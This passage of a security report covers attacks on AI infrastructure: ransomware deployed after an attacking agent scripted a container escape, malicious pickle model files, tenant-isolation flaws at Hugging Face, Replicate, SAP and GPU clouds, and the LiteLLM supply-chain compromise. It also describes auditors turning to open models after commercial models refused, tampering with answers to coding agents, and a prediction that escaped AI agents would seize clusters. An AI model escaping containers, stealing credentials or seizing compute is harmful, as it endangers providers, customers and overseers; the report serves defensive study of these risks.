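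ENCFORGE generates a new key on each run, encrypts the files with it, then encrypts that key with a public key whose matching private key only the attackers hold. They could therefore restore the files if the victim paid, unlike in the first attack. ENCFORGE has no function for sending data out, so it can't steal the models.

When the agent failed to download ENCFORGE into its container, it wrote and revised a series of scripts to escape to the host, and had a working version in under five and a half minutes. Clark gives no count of encrypted files and names no organisation that lost a model. The Langflow server may have been a decoy, since Clark mentions planted text and a "jail" in the first report. The attack is therefore good evidence of the operator's intent, but it doesn't show that anyone has lost a model this way.

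### Backing up model weights

Clark says that organisations often can't restore encrypted models, and cites a Sysdig estimate that rebuilding one costs $75,000 to $500,000. But weights are ordinary files, so an intact copy works exactly as well as the original, and Clark also recommends keeping copies. Destroying the weights makes a service unavailable, but a good backup can reduce the loss from months to a few hours.

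A finished model is easy to back up because its weights don't change while it answers requests. An open model with 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 140 GB. Storing a copy at an assumed two cents per gigabyte costs $2.80 a month, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could restore it in about two minutes. Anyone who uses an open model unchanged can also download it again. Removing the intruder and rebuilding the machines would probably take up most of the outage.

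A company training a model needs regular copies of the model's current state, called *checkpoints*. If a 30-day run costs $300,000 and the company stores a checkpoint elsewhere once a day, an attack destroys at most about $10,000 worth of computing. With weekly checkpoints, the limit is about $70,000. The company also needs copies of the training data, the code and any document indexes. Clark notes that training data often sits on the same machine as the model, so one attack can destroy both the model and the data needed to rebuild it.

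The backup has to be out of the intruder's reach. If the model server's credentials allow someone to delete the copies, an agent that collects those credentials can delete them too. Clark recommends offline copies or *immutable* ones, which nobody can change or delete for a set period. A company should also practise restoring the copies. It should keep a record of each file's *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, because an intruder may have altered the weights before the last backup. Backups don't prevent theft, and each extra copy also has to be protected.

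## Malicious models uploaded to shared hosting platforms

Some platforms let customers upload their own models and run them on shared machines. The largest, Hugging Face, hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). A model can contain a program, so a malicious customer may be able to run code inside the provider's systems without breaking in. Tenant isolation determines how much further the customer can get, and Wiz showed in 2024 that it was weak on three platforms.

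### Why a model file can be a program

To share a model, a developer has to convert it from objects in a computer's memory into a file. Python, the language most AI developers use, has a built-in format for this called *pickle*. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, and Python carries them out in order when it loads the file.

Most pickle instructions are harmless, such as creating a list or adding a number to it. But to rebuild more complicated objects, such as the large grids of numbers that hold a model's weights, pickle also has instructions that fetch a function by name from the software on the machine and call it with values from the file. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the file can name almost any function, including one that runs whatever code it receives. That code runs during loading, before anyone uses the model, and has the same rights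 as the program that loads the file. The model may still work normally afterwards.

Security researchers have warned about pickle since 2011, according to *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), but PyTorch, the main framework for developing models, adopted it for its convenience. *PICKLEBALL* also mentions attackers using pickle in Hugging Face models to steal credentials or open reverse shells. *SafePickle* (2026) reports that 95% of malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle.

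Hugging Face released a safer format, *safetensors*, in September 2022. A safetensors file has a header that describes the grids of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. It contains no instructions, so a loader has nothing to run. The header can't exceed 100 MB, which prevents a malformed file from filling memory. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports on an outside security review.

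A computer also needs code that specifies how to combine the numbers in a model. Standard software includes this code for common types of model, but developers of a new type often publish their own Python code along with the weights. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, examined about 45,000 repositories with such code on five platforms. If a user agrees to trust the code, it runs with all of that user's permissions. A model that comes with code can therefore be dangerous even if its weights are in safetensors.

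### Hugging Face

Wiz tested Hugging Face's Inference API, a service that lets people try models on the website. Wiz copied the gpt2 model, altered the file so that loading it would open a reverse shell, and uploaded it as a private model. When Wiz sent the model a prompt, Hugging Face's server loaded the file and ran Wiz's code in a pod on a Kubernetes cluster hosted by Amazon.

The pod could reach its node's metadata service. Wiz used the credentials it found there to get a Kubernetes token with the node's rights, then listed the cluster's pods and read stored secrets. It concluded that an attacker could have reached other customers' models. Wiz also wrote about container escape techniques, but the code in its published steps didn't need to escape its container because it could get the node's credentials over the network.

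Wiz recommended a newer version of the metadata service that limits how many network hops a reply can travel. The limit can be set so that replies reach the machine but not its pods, which are one hop further away.

Wiz also tested Spaces, where customers host small applications by supplying instructions for building a container. Hugging Face isolated the finished application fairly well, so Wiz put its code in the build step, which ran in a different environment. From there, the code could reach an internal registry that stored many customers' containers and overwrite any of them, so an attacker could have replaced a customer's application with an altered version. Wiz advised requiring a login even for internal registries and restricting access to them.

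Hugging Face said it had resolved all the issues related to the attack. Neither company said whether anyone else had exploited them earlier.

### Replicate

Replicate's customers upload a model and the software it needs as a container, so running customers' code is part of the service. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes a test in which Wiz uploaded a malicious container and became administrator inside it. The container had no Kubernetes credentials and Wiz couldn't easily escape to the node, so the method it had used at Hugging Face would have failed.

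But the container shared a pod, and therefore a network connection, with a Replicate program called director, which passed requests to the model. Wiz could read director's traffic because it was unencrypted and the customer's container had the network privileges needed to intercept it. Some of the traffic went to a database that held a queue of requests from many customers.

Wiz didn't have the database password, but director had already logged in, so Wiz inserted its own commands into the open connection. It picked out a request it had made from a second account and changed the address to which Replicate would send updates. Replicate then sent the prompt and the answer to a server that Wiz controlled, and Wiz could alter the answer. An attacker could have done the same to other customers' requests.

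In *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, three Replicate employees (usernames nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke) explained how this had happened. They knew director's traffic needed encryption, but thought network isolation gave them time to add it. They had not noticed that the two containers shared a network. On 2 February 2024, just over two weeks after Wiz's report, Replicate removed network privileges from all model containers. It has encrypted all internal traffic from model pods since 20 February. Either measure would have blocked this attack. The employees found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

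### SAP AI Core

The German business software company SAP lets customers train and run models on its AI Core service. Many customers give the service their database and cloud account credentials so that it can use their data, which makes a break-in more serious.

SAP also lets customers run their own code. It sent each pod's traffic through a proxy in a second container, and the proxy blocked access to most of the internal network. SAP stopped customers from running their code as administrator, but they could choose any other user identity, including the proxy's own. The filter didn't apply to the proxy's traffic, so choosing that identity was enough to get past it, according to Wiz's *SAPwned*.

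Wiz then found several internal systems that didn't ask for a login:

- A log server revealed AWS credentials, which opened a store of logs from SAP's services and customers' pods.
- Six shared file systems held code and training data, sorted by customer.
- A program for installing software on the cluster revealed credentials for SAP's internal container registry. It also let Wiz make itself administrator of the whole cluster.

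With administrator access, Wiz could read customers' stored cloud and database credentials. It could also have spread the attack further by altering the containers that SAP's own services used.

Wiz reported its findings on 25 January 2024, and SAP fixed the first flaw on 16 February. Twelve days later, Wiz got around the fix using two new flaws. SAP had fixed all the flaws by 15 May, and Wiz says no customer data was compromised. SAP had relied too heavily on the proxy to protect its internal systems. If those systems had required a login, getting past the proxy would probably have been a minor problem.

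### Why scanning did not suffice

Hugging Face scanned uploaded pickle files and put warnings on suspicious ones, but it still ran the flagged files on its own servers if a customer asked. The warnings could help someone decide whether to download a model but did not protect the servers.

Hugging Face said that it could ban pickle, do nothing, or find a middle ground. A ban would have broken many legitimate models, so it chose the middle ground, with scans, warnings, support for safetensors and stronger separation of the systems that run models. This was reasonable as long as the separation worked, because the scanner wasn't accurate enough to block files automatically.

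A scanner typically reads a file's instructions without running them and checks the functions they name. Some scanners use a *denylist* of dangerous functions, which misses any that its developers haven't thought of. Others use an *allowlist* of safe functions and flag any file that names a function not on the list, including many harmless files. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes an allowlist scanner that can also enforce its list while a file loads.

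Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, compared three scanners:

| Scanner | Type of list | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged, of those scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | Both | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 98.3% | 99.6% |

Hugging Face uses PickleScan. If one pickle file in a thousand were malicious and PickleScan caught all of them, it would still flag about 250 harmless files for each malicious one at the false-positive rate in the table, and few people would keep taking its warnings seriously. The real rate may be lower, because Hugging Face had no scan result for most of the harmless files in the comparison. But the sample also included 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe, all of which Qin and colleagues classed as harmless.

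Scanners also miss malicious files, sometimes because they read a file differently from the program that loads it. In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that Hugging Face's scans hadn't flagged as unsafe. According to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, PickleScan checked whether a file was valid before scanning it. Python carries out each instruction as it reads it, so a file broken near the end can do damage before Python reaches the error. Hugging Face quickly removed both models. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) showed that malicious files can still get past leading scanners and PyTorch's restricted loader.

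Better scanning would have made little difference at Replicate or SAP, because their customers were allowed to run any program they liked.

### NVIDIAScape

In May 2025, Wiz reported CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which many AI services use to give containers access to NVIDIA GPUs. The flaw, which Wiz calls NVIDIAScape, let a malicious container take over the machine it ran on.

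A container can't normally use the machine's GPU. During setup, the toolkit runs a helper program that connects the container to the GPU and its driver. The helper works outside the container and needs administrator rights on the machine.

Every container also comes with settings for its programs, called *environment variables*. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, the toolkit passed these settings to the helper too. One standard Linux setting makes a program load extra code when it starts, and the helper could load that code from the container's own files. An attacker who supplied both the setting and the code could therefore run the code outside the container with administrator rights, then steal or alter the data and models of every customer on the machine. A program with such broad rights should never accept settings from a container that may be hostile.

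NVIDIA rated the flaw's severity 9.0 out of 10 (GCVE, 2025). The flaw affects the toolkit up to version 1.17.7, although versions before 1.17.5 are vulnerable only in one mode of operation. It also affects versions up to 25.3.0 of NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters. AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* lists toolkit 1.17.8 and GPU Operator 25.3.1 as the fixed versions, but Wiz counts GPU Operator 25.3.1 as vulnerable, so operators should check which version of the toolkit they have. Those who couldn't update right away could switch off the helper.

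One flaw affected many providers because they used the same NVIDIA toolkit, even if they shared no data centre or other supplier. Firewalls didn't help because an attacker could sign up as a customer and upload a container. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation on 18 July 2025, only a day after Wiz published the details. NVIDIA had released a fix by then, but each provider had to install it. A 2026 audit of 25 GPU clouds looked at how many were still vulnerable.

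An earlier flaw in the same toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, could let an attacker escape the container and reach all of the machine's files. The toolkit checked a list of file locations in the container, then connected them to the machine's files one by one. The first connection could change where a later, already approved location led.

Ben-Sasson and Riancho, researchers at Wiz, used this flaw on two platforms. At Replicate, they found the password for the central database that held customers' requests. Replicate's fixes of February 2024 couldn't prevent this, because they protected the network traffic and the password was on the machine. At DigitalOcean, the machine held credentials for a Kubernetes cluster of more than 700 nodes, which gave access to models, source code and customers' secrets. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.16.2. Ben-Sasson and Riancho advise against relying on containers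 alone and suggest adding virtual machines or similar protection.

### Changes in formats, loaders and isolation

Developers of new models have largely moved away from pickle. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 9.3% of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Kellas and colleagues had found them in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the earlier one includes old models, many of which people still download. Users downloaded repositories containing pickle files 2.1 billion times in March 2025, though many of these repositories also offered a safetensors version.

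Safetensors is now the default format for sharing models on Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), control of the project passed to the Linux Foundation in April 2026, and developers are working to make the format usable within PyTorch.

PyTorch has also made loading pickle files safer. Since version 2.6, its standard loading function has let files call only a short list of functions unless the user turns the restriction off. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* cites an attack on large clusters by an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, as an example of why the change was needed.

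The restriction stops some legitimate models from loading. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that contained only pickle models, and 219 had at least one model that wouldn't load. Some software, such as the language-processing library Flair, therefore turns the restriction off to load its own models. One of Flair's models has over a million downloads, and Hugging Face's scanner wrongly marks it as suspicious. A user who wants that model has to trust it or examine the code.

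Kellas and colleagues propose giving each library its own list of allowed functions, which their tool works out from the library's code. The tool blocked all 84 malicious models in their test and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, also considers how a file uses each function. It caught all 92 malicious models in their test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. Each tool's developers assembled their own test set, and attackers haven't yet had much time to look for ways around either tool.

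Safer defaults also don't help if other software bypasses them or people use old versions. In April, OSV's *GHSA-69w3-r845-3855* (2026) described a flaw in Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library that could let a saved training file run malicious code with PyTorch versions before 2.6. In July, Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) reported a similar flaw in an image library, which was fixed in version 1.0.26.

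PyTorch 2.11 asks for confirmation before running a model's Python code from a repository that the user hasn't marked as trusted. Earlier versions only gave a warning by default. The prompt should help a researcher who loads a model manually, but a server that loads models automatically has nobody to answer it.

It is harder to tell whether platforms have improved their isolation. Replicate described specific changes, while Hugging Face said only that it had separated and strengthened the systems that run models. Customers can't easily check such statements. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an intruder got into part of its production infrastructure in July 2026.

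## An audit of 25 GPU cloud providers in 2026

Customers of a GPU cloud usually have to trust the provider's claim that it keeps tenants apart. SemiAnalysis, a research company that rates GPU clouds, tested that claim on 32 clusters at 25 providers, mostly between April and July 2026. It published the results on 30 August in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026).

### How the tests worked

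Each provider gave SemiAnalysis a cluster, and the testers worked with the access a paying customer would have. They compared the installed software with the oldest versions that have no known flaws and checked the settings that separate tenants. They looked only for flaws that were already public, some for more than three years. The strongest commercial models refused to help, so the testers wrote most of their test programs by hand or with open models such as DeepSeek V4, which an attacker could also have used.

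In the most serious test, the testers ran code in another tenant's environment, using a second account of their own as the target. In other tests they saw information about real customers, including banks, universities, AI companies and the national intelligence agency of one of the world's ten largest economies. Much of it was *metadata*, such as the names of machines and how busy they were.

Nanos and colleagues told every provider what they had found and how to fix it, and set a 90-day deadline. They say that no deadline expired, and that for each finding they either checked the repair or received written confirmation of it. When a provider was slow to respond or hostile, they gave the details to its customers, prospective customers and investors. This probably sped up some repairs, but it also told more people about flaws that were still open.

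### Separate control planes on shared machines

In the worst case, the provider used vCluster, software that gives each tenant of a Kubernetes cluster its own control plane. It ran vCluster on *shared nodes*, where one large cluster owns all the machines and runs different tenants' containers side by side, rather than on *private nodes*, where each tenant has separate machines. With shared nodes, a tenant seems to have a whole cluster, but all tenants share the real control plane underneath. vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) explains that a separate control plane does not stop a container escape on a machine that two tenants share. The company's documentation tells providers to use private nodes for tenants who need strong isolation.

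The testers first noticed that they could see the names of other tenants' workspaces and details of the physical machines. They then found three more faults:

- The software on the cluster was more than two years out of date, including the program that manages the GPUs for all tenants.
- The cluster did not properly enforce a rule that blocks traffic between pods unless the operator allows it.
- The *kubelet*, the management program on each node, was reachable from the internet.

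Together these faults gave an attacker three possible ways to obtain other tenants' credentials and run code in their environments. The testers built a working demonstration of one in an afternoon. On private nodes, the outdated software and the missing traffic rule would mostly have endangered the tenant's own containers, but these nodes were shared, and nothing else protected the other tenants.

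The provider fixed the cluster after a few months and several reminders, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following its recommendations. The company behind vCluster learned of the findings before publication and helped with the redesign. It sells software for running private nodes, so it has an interest in stressing the danger of shared ones, but it was in direct contact with the provider and confirms the main facts.

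CoreWeave's early service used the same design, vCluster with shared nodes, and CoreWeave later spent years building its own Kubernetes service to separate customers properly. The company behind vCluster thinks newer companies repeat the mistake because they are in a hurry to earn money from their GPUs and assume that rules about where containers may run will separate customers well enough.

### From one cluster to customers' coding agents

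One tenant on the faulty cluster was a well-known inference provider. It sold answers from open models directly and through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many inference providers. Nanos and colleagues concluded that any other tenant could have used a simple attack to read prompts from the provider's customers, and might have been able to alter the answers.

Altered answers are especially dangerous for coding agents because a model's answer to an agent often contains a command to run, such as one that installs a package. An intruder on the model server could replace that command. The replacement would reach the agent over an encrypted connection from the expected company, with no obvious sign of tampering. If the developer had let the agent run commands without approval, the intruder's command would run on the developer's computer or in their company's build pipeline, where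 it could collect credentials. A wrong setting at a GPU cloud could therefore lead to break-ins at companies that are not its customers.

Nobody has reported that an intruder did this. The testers ran code only in their own second account, and they published no evidence of having read or changed the inference provider's traffic. But an attacker who can run code on a model server would need to do little more to change what it sends. Asking developers to approve each command would help only if they read the commands carefully, which is hard when an agent issues hundreds in a day.

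Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, responded to the findings by predicting that AI agents that escape human control would try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reproduces his post.

### A monitoring key for every tenant

Another provider gave its customers charts of their machines' activity in Grafana, a widely used dashboard program. Grafana drew its data from a Prometheus database, which stored measurements and was shared by all tenants. The testers' dashboard first showed their own four machines and, by mistake, someone else's machine.

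After the provider corrected the display, the testers found that the key the dashboard used to query the database could read every tenant's data. The provider had separated tenants only in the display, so anyone who queried the database directly could bypass that separation. To fix this, either the database must check which tenant is making each query, or each tenant needs a key that works only for its own data.

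The exposed data included GPU use, storage use by folder, project names and readings from firewalls and network switches. It also showed customers of companies that resold the provider's GPUs. For tenants that ran vLLM, it included the number of requests and the time to first token. An attacker trying to fill a model server's memory would normally have to estimate its load from its response times, but could have looked up much of that information with this key. The intelligence agency was one of this provider's customers. Nanos and colleagues report that the provider fixed the exposure of the agency's information within a week and that they checked the fix.

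### Partitions on the GPU network

Servers in a GPU cluster usually have two networks. One connects them to the internet, and the other, much faster, connects them to each other so that many GPUs can work on one model. The fast network often uses *InfiniBand*, which separates tenants through *partitions*. Each partition has a key, and machines can communicate only if they share a partition. A default partition can include every machine on the network.

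One provider had created a partition for the testers but left the default one active. It had also failed to set up the key that protects the network's central directory. The testers queried the directory and received 532 names of machines and other endpoints, some of which identified other customers. They stopped there and told the provider to delete the default partition's key and change the directory key.

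At another provider, the testers' four nodes belonged both to their own partition and to the default one. The testers could see 80 nodes on the network, but a basic connection test between their own four failed. The provider had not set the key that stops a machine from changing the settings of network devices. It said it had rushed to hand over the machines before it finished preparing the cluster for production.

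That provider also confirmed that one of its own keys allowed administrator login on every node without a password, so stealing that key would have been enough to control the cluster.

The misconfigured partitions removed one barrier and gave a potential intruder a list of machine names to target. InfiniBand lets servers read each other's memory directly, but to read a machine's data, the intruder would still have to get past further keys that protect its memory. The testers did not report trying to do so.

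### Old container software

SemiAnalysis also tested for NVIDIAScape, the flaw that lets a malicious container take over its host. Several providers were still vulnerable a year after NVIDIA released a fix. Nanos and colleagues do not say how many.

At these providers the container ran inside a virtual machine, so the testers gained administrator access to the virtual machine but not to the physical server. They did not try to break out of the virtual machine. It therefore limited the damage, at least against an attacker who could not also escape it.

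Some results depended on which product the testers examined. In one comparison, Microsoft's Azure passed all four version checks, which covered NVIDIA's CUDA software, two container programs and the network cards' firmware. But Azure's NVIDIA driver was too old on both cluster types that SemiAnalysis tested. An unnamed provider with a low rating failed all four checks in the same comparison. Its version of Docker had a flaw that could let a malicious container run code as administrator on the host when someone copied files with Docker's copy command. A failed version check shows only that a known flaw may be present, and some flaws can't be exploited in a particular setup.

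Only a few of the providers automatically monitored for new security notices. Most of the others installed updates on a fixed schedule, monthly or less often.

### The computer inside the network card

Many GPU servers connect to the network through a BlueField card from NVIDIA, which is a small computer with its own processor, memory and copy of Linux. NVIDIA calls this type of card a *data processing unit* (DPU). Cloud companies use it to run the firewall and the rules that separate tenants' networks, which keeps those rules off the machine the tenant controls.

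By default, though, the card trusts its server's administrator and gives them a private link to its internal computer. In an ordinary company the administrator is an employee, but a customer who rents a whole server from a GPU cloud is often its administrator. The default then gives that customer a way into the system that is supposed to confine them.

The testers checked only a few providers for this link and found it on at least one server. They did not report using it to alter a card. A hostile customer might have used it to change the traffic rules or replace the card's operating system, since NVIDIA's documented installation method uses the same link.

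The change could also remain after the customer leaves. Between tenants, a provider normally erases the server's disks and reinstalls its software, but this does not affect the network card, which stores its software separately. The next tenant could then receive a clean server with a compromised card. To prevent this, a provider can switch the card to a mode that blocks access from the server, and reinstall the card's own software between tenants.

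Outside the audit, researchers at Accomplish found a simpler flaw of the same kind in Cloudflare's container service. It could expose data that earlier workloads had left on a disk. Cloudflare (2026) disclosed the flaw in September 2026.

### Weighing the findings

The report's title says "most" neoclouds are bad at security, but the report has no table of how many providers failed each test. It describes one case of code execution across tenants, one shared monitoring key, two badly partitioned networks, container escapes at several providers and at least one exposed network card. It leaves nearly all the providers unnamed, so customers can't tell whether theirs was affected, and other researchers can't check the results.

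Even with a full count, the industry-wide share would be uncertain. If exactly one of 25 randomly chosen providers had allowed code execution across tenants, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%. The providers were also not a random sample. They had agreed to a review, so they may have been more confident than average. But the network that a provider had rushed into service for the testers may have been worse than what its customers normally get.

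SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest, since it sells research and consulting on the AI industry. Its ratings matter to the companies it tests. vCluster (2026) says that buyers use them to draw up shortlists, and notes that the security criteria name its own product. CoreWeave's *SemiAnalysis’s Platinum ClusterMAX™ Rating* advertises the top grade. Alarming security findings draw attention to the ratings. But the individual findings are specific and technically ordinary, and most providers would have had a strong motive to dispute them publicly if they were false.

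In April 2026, one provider's marketing staff twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or soften a sentence in an earlier rating. SemiAnalysis had written that it could see other customers' endpoints on the provider's network, apparently one of the two networks described above. The staff argued that the sentence could harm the brand and that engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the sentence but corrected the date of the test from December to November. The provider was right that readers should know about the repair, but removing the finding would have hidden a past failure that a customer might reasonably want to ask about.

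SemiAnalysis published its full ratings on 23 September. Nanos and colleagues reviewed 77 providers and gave medals to 19. The ratings also cover matters such as price, speed and support, so they don't show how many providers failed on security.

A customer's account offers some support. According to *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds* (Prior, 2026), Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, evaluated several leading neoclouds and trusted only one with customers' work. He said some of the others lacked a "basic understanding of tenant isolation mechanisms", but gave no technical details. Prior takes the trusted provider to be Nebius, which counts Databricks as a customer.

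### Counting published vulnerabilities

SemiAnalysis expected to find AI causing a surge in newly published flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find security flaws by itself, and had given selected organisations access through Project Glasswing. Nanos and colleagues saw no clear rise in quarterly entries in the CVE catalogue for five products that GPU clouds depend on: NVIDIA's GPU driver, CUDA, PyTorch, Kubernetes and Docker. The Linux kernel was heading for a record number of entries in August, but its June figure was close to the usual level, and the overall change was not statistically significant.

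They found two exceptions. Members of Project Glasswing published significantly more flaws than a year earlier, compared with similar organisations outside it. Published flaws in NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software also increased. Nanos and colleagues suggest that Glasswing members may want to show off how many bugs they fix, and that AI software is changing faster and gaining users, so people would find more flaws in it anyway. They also acknowledge that they ran many tests that showed nothing, which makes it more likely that the occasional positive result arose by chance.

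Their general conclusion did not hold up. The research group Epoch AI counts all published entries, and its figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* show a steep rise in 2026:

| Month | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January | 4,249 | 4,275 |
| April | 4,028 | 5,649 |
| July | 3,725 | 9,756 |
| September | 4,312 | 14,922 |
| November | 3,009 | 17,223 |

By July, a month before SemiAnalysis published, the monthly total was 2.6 times that of a year earlier. Epoch AI also found a rise in serious flaws at large, established organisations. In July, 21 large vendors and open-source projects published about 2,500 high- or critical-severity flaws. The monthly record before the Mythos announcement was about 490. SemiAnalysis had chosen a few products with relatively few entries per quarter, and a test on so little data can easily miss a real change. The subtitle of *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos,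 Cloutier and colleagues, 2026), published on 30 November, includes "Rising CVE Counts", so SemiAnalysis may since have changed its view.

The totals are still hard to interpret, partly because they count flaws by publication date, which may be months after discovery. By late May, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious bugs, many of which were not yet public. The total also rose after February 2024, when the Linux developers gained the right to issue their own CVE entries and began assigning them to thousands of routine bug fixes, although Linux's security had not changed. Some of the increase in 2026 may come from more people looking for bugs, whether or not AI makes each search more productive.

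More published flaws do not necessarily mean more attacks. Cisco Talos (2026), the security research arm of the network company Cisco, found that 49% more flaws were published in the first half of 2026 than a year before, but additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws grew by only 13%. Google's figures suggest a larger increase in exploited flaws. It counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, or about two-thirds more per month (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

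Google's researchers think that attackers may be using AI mainly to study published flaws and their fixes, and less to discover new ones. After a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software was disclosed, Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days and five more within a week. A GPU cloud that updates its software once a month would have been exposed for about two weeks on average. The software on the shared vCluster system in the audit was more than two years out of date.

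## The LiteLLM package compromise of March 2026

Prompt updates fix known flaws, but they can also bring malicious code into a company. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the LiteLLM gateway, and computers set to install the newest version downloaded them automatically. Security researchers attribute the attack to a criminal group called TeamPCP. The group had obtained the credential it needed through a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their code.

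### Why a gateway is worth attacking

AI companies use different request formats for their models. According to Wiz's *Three's a Crowd*, LiteLLM lets developers reach more than 100 models through OpenAI's format. Developers can switch from one company's model to another's without rewriting their programs. Some use LiteLLM as a library inside their own software, and others run it as a gateway for a whole company.

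According to NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise*, this compromise was especially severe because a gateway holds provider keys. The library also runs on developers' computers and in build pipelines, which often hold credentials for cloud accounts, databases and package registries.

Many people have LiteLLM installed without having chosen it, because other software depends on it. CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool* counts 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on LiteLLM and reports that 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. Someone who installed an AI agent framework that morning could have received the malicious code along with it.

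### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The scanner was Trivy, Aqua Security's tool for finding known flaws in software. The security company Akamai (2026) traces the campaign to a misconfigured step in Trivy's GitHub build process, which let the attackers steal an access token about three weeks before they used it. OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) notes that nobody revoked the stolen credential in the meantime.

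Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) gives this sequence:

| Date | Target | What the attackers published or changed |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Trivy | Version 0.69.4 and two GitHub build steps |
| 20–22 March | npm, the main registry for JavaScript | More than 40 packages |
| 23 March | Checkmarx, a security company | Two GitHub build steps and two extensions for code editors |
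| 24 March | LiteLLM | Versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 |
| 27 March | Telnyx, a package for phone services | Versions 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 |

Each theft supplied credentials for later attacks. On npm, the attackers automated this with a program that collected publishing tokens from infected machines, looked up which packages the tokens could change and published malicious versions of them. The same infrastructure served a script for Kubernetes clusters. If a machine's time zone and language settings suggested that it was in Iran, the script erased the machine's files and restarted it. On other machines, it installed a backdoor.

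Trivy's own release system published the malicious version to several registries. The attackers also moved nearly all the *tags* on one of Trivy's build steps to their own code. A tag is a label that developers attach to a version of their code, and anyone with sufficient rights can later move it to different code. Build pipelines set to use an old, trusted version of this step therefore received the attackers' code.

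*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), describes three weaknesses in the company's build pipeline. The pipeline fetched Trivy without specifying a version, and it ran all its steps in one shared environment. That environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI and in container registries, so the malicious scanner could read credentials it did not need.

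The attackers used the PyPI credential to upload their versions directly. LiteLLM's source code on GitHub stayed clean, so a customer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* treats this mismatch between source code and published package as the main warning sign. A tool can detect it by comparing the two, although legitimate packages also contain some files that the build process creates.

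### What the malicious versions did

Both versions searched the machine for credentials, including SSH keys, cloud and database passwords, Kubernetes tokens, build-pipeline secrets and cryptocurrency wallets. They encrypted what they found and sent it to an address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own.

The code also installed a background service whose name suggested a system monitor. This service regularly contacted the attackers' server and ran any program it found there. If the code found a Kubernetes token with enough rights, it tried to start pods with broad access to the cluster's machines, according to Datadog Security Labs. An operator could have blocked this step by denying LiteLLM's service account the right to create pods.

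In version 1.82.7, the malicious code ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. Version 1.82.8 added a file that ran the code whenever Python started, even for a program that never used LiteLLM. Merely having this version installed was therefore dangerous on any machine that ran Python.

The installed Telnyx packages downloaded an audio file and decoded the second stage hidden in it. Datadog Security Labs found that these packages encrypted stolen data with the same public key as the LiteLLM versions. This is strong evidence that the same group was responsible for both, because only the holder of the matching private key could read the data.

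### How long the versions were available

Reports of the exposure range from about 40 minutes to about three hours:

| Source | Time available on 24 March |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes |
| CryptoSlate | 46 minutes |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Snyk | About 3 hours |

Sources disagree about when the compromised LiteLLM packages stopped being available. The best source is PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), because PyPI received the uploads and blocked them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the upload at 10:39 UTC. Counting from then, PyPI's figure for the time from upload to *quarantine*, which stops further downloads, means that the quarantine began at about 13:11. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* says the packages were available until about 13:38. LiteLLM's account has them unavailable much earlier, over half an hour before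 PyPI received its first user report, which came 79 minutes after the upload.

LiteLLM published a volunteer's scripts for finding affected build jobs, but by default they searched only up to 12:44 UTC. A company that relied on them could have missed nearly half an hour of exposure. LiteLLM's written advice, to check everything installed up to 16:00, was safer.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. LiteLLM normally had about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 260,000 in 2 hours 32 minutes. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of all installations were fetching the newest version. The official LiteLLM container, which specified its versions, and LiteLLM's own cloud service were not affected.

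### Why deleting the package was not enough

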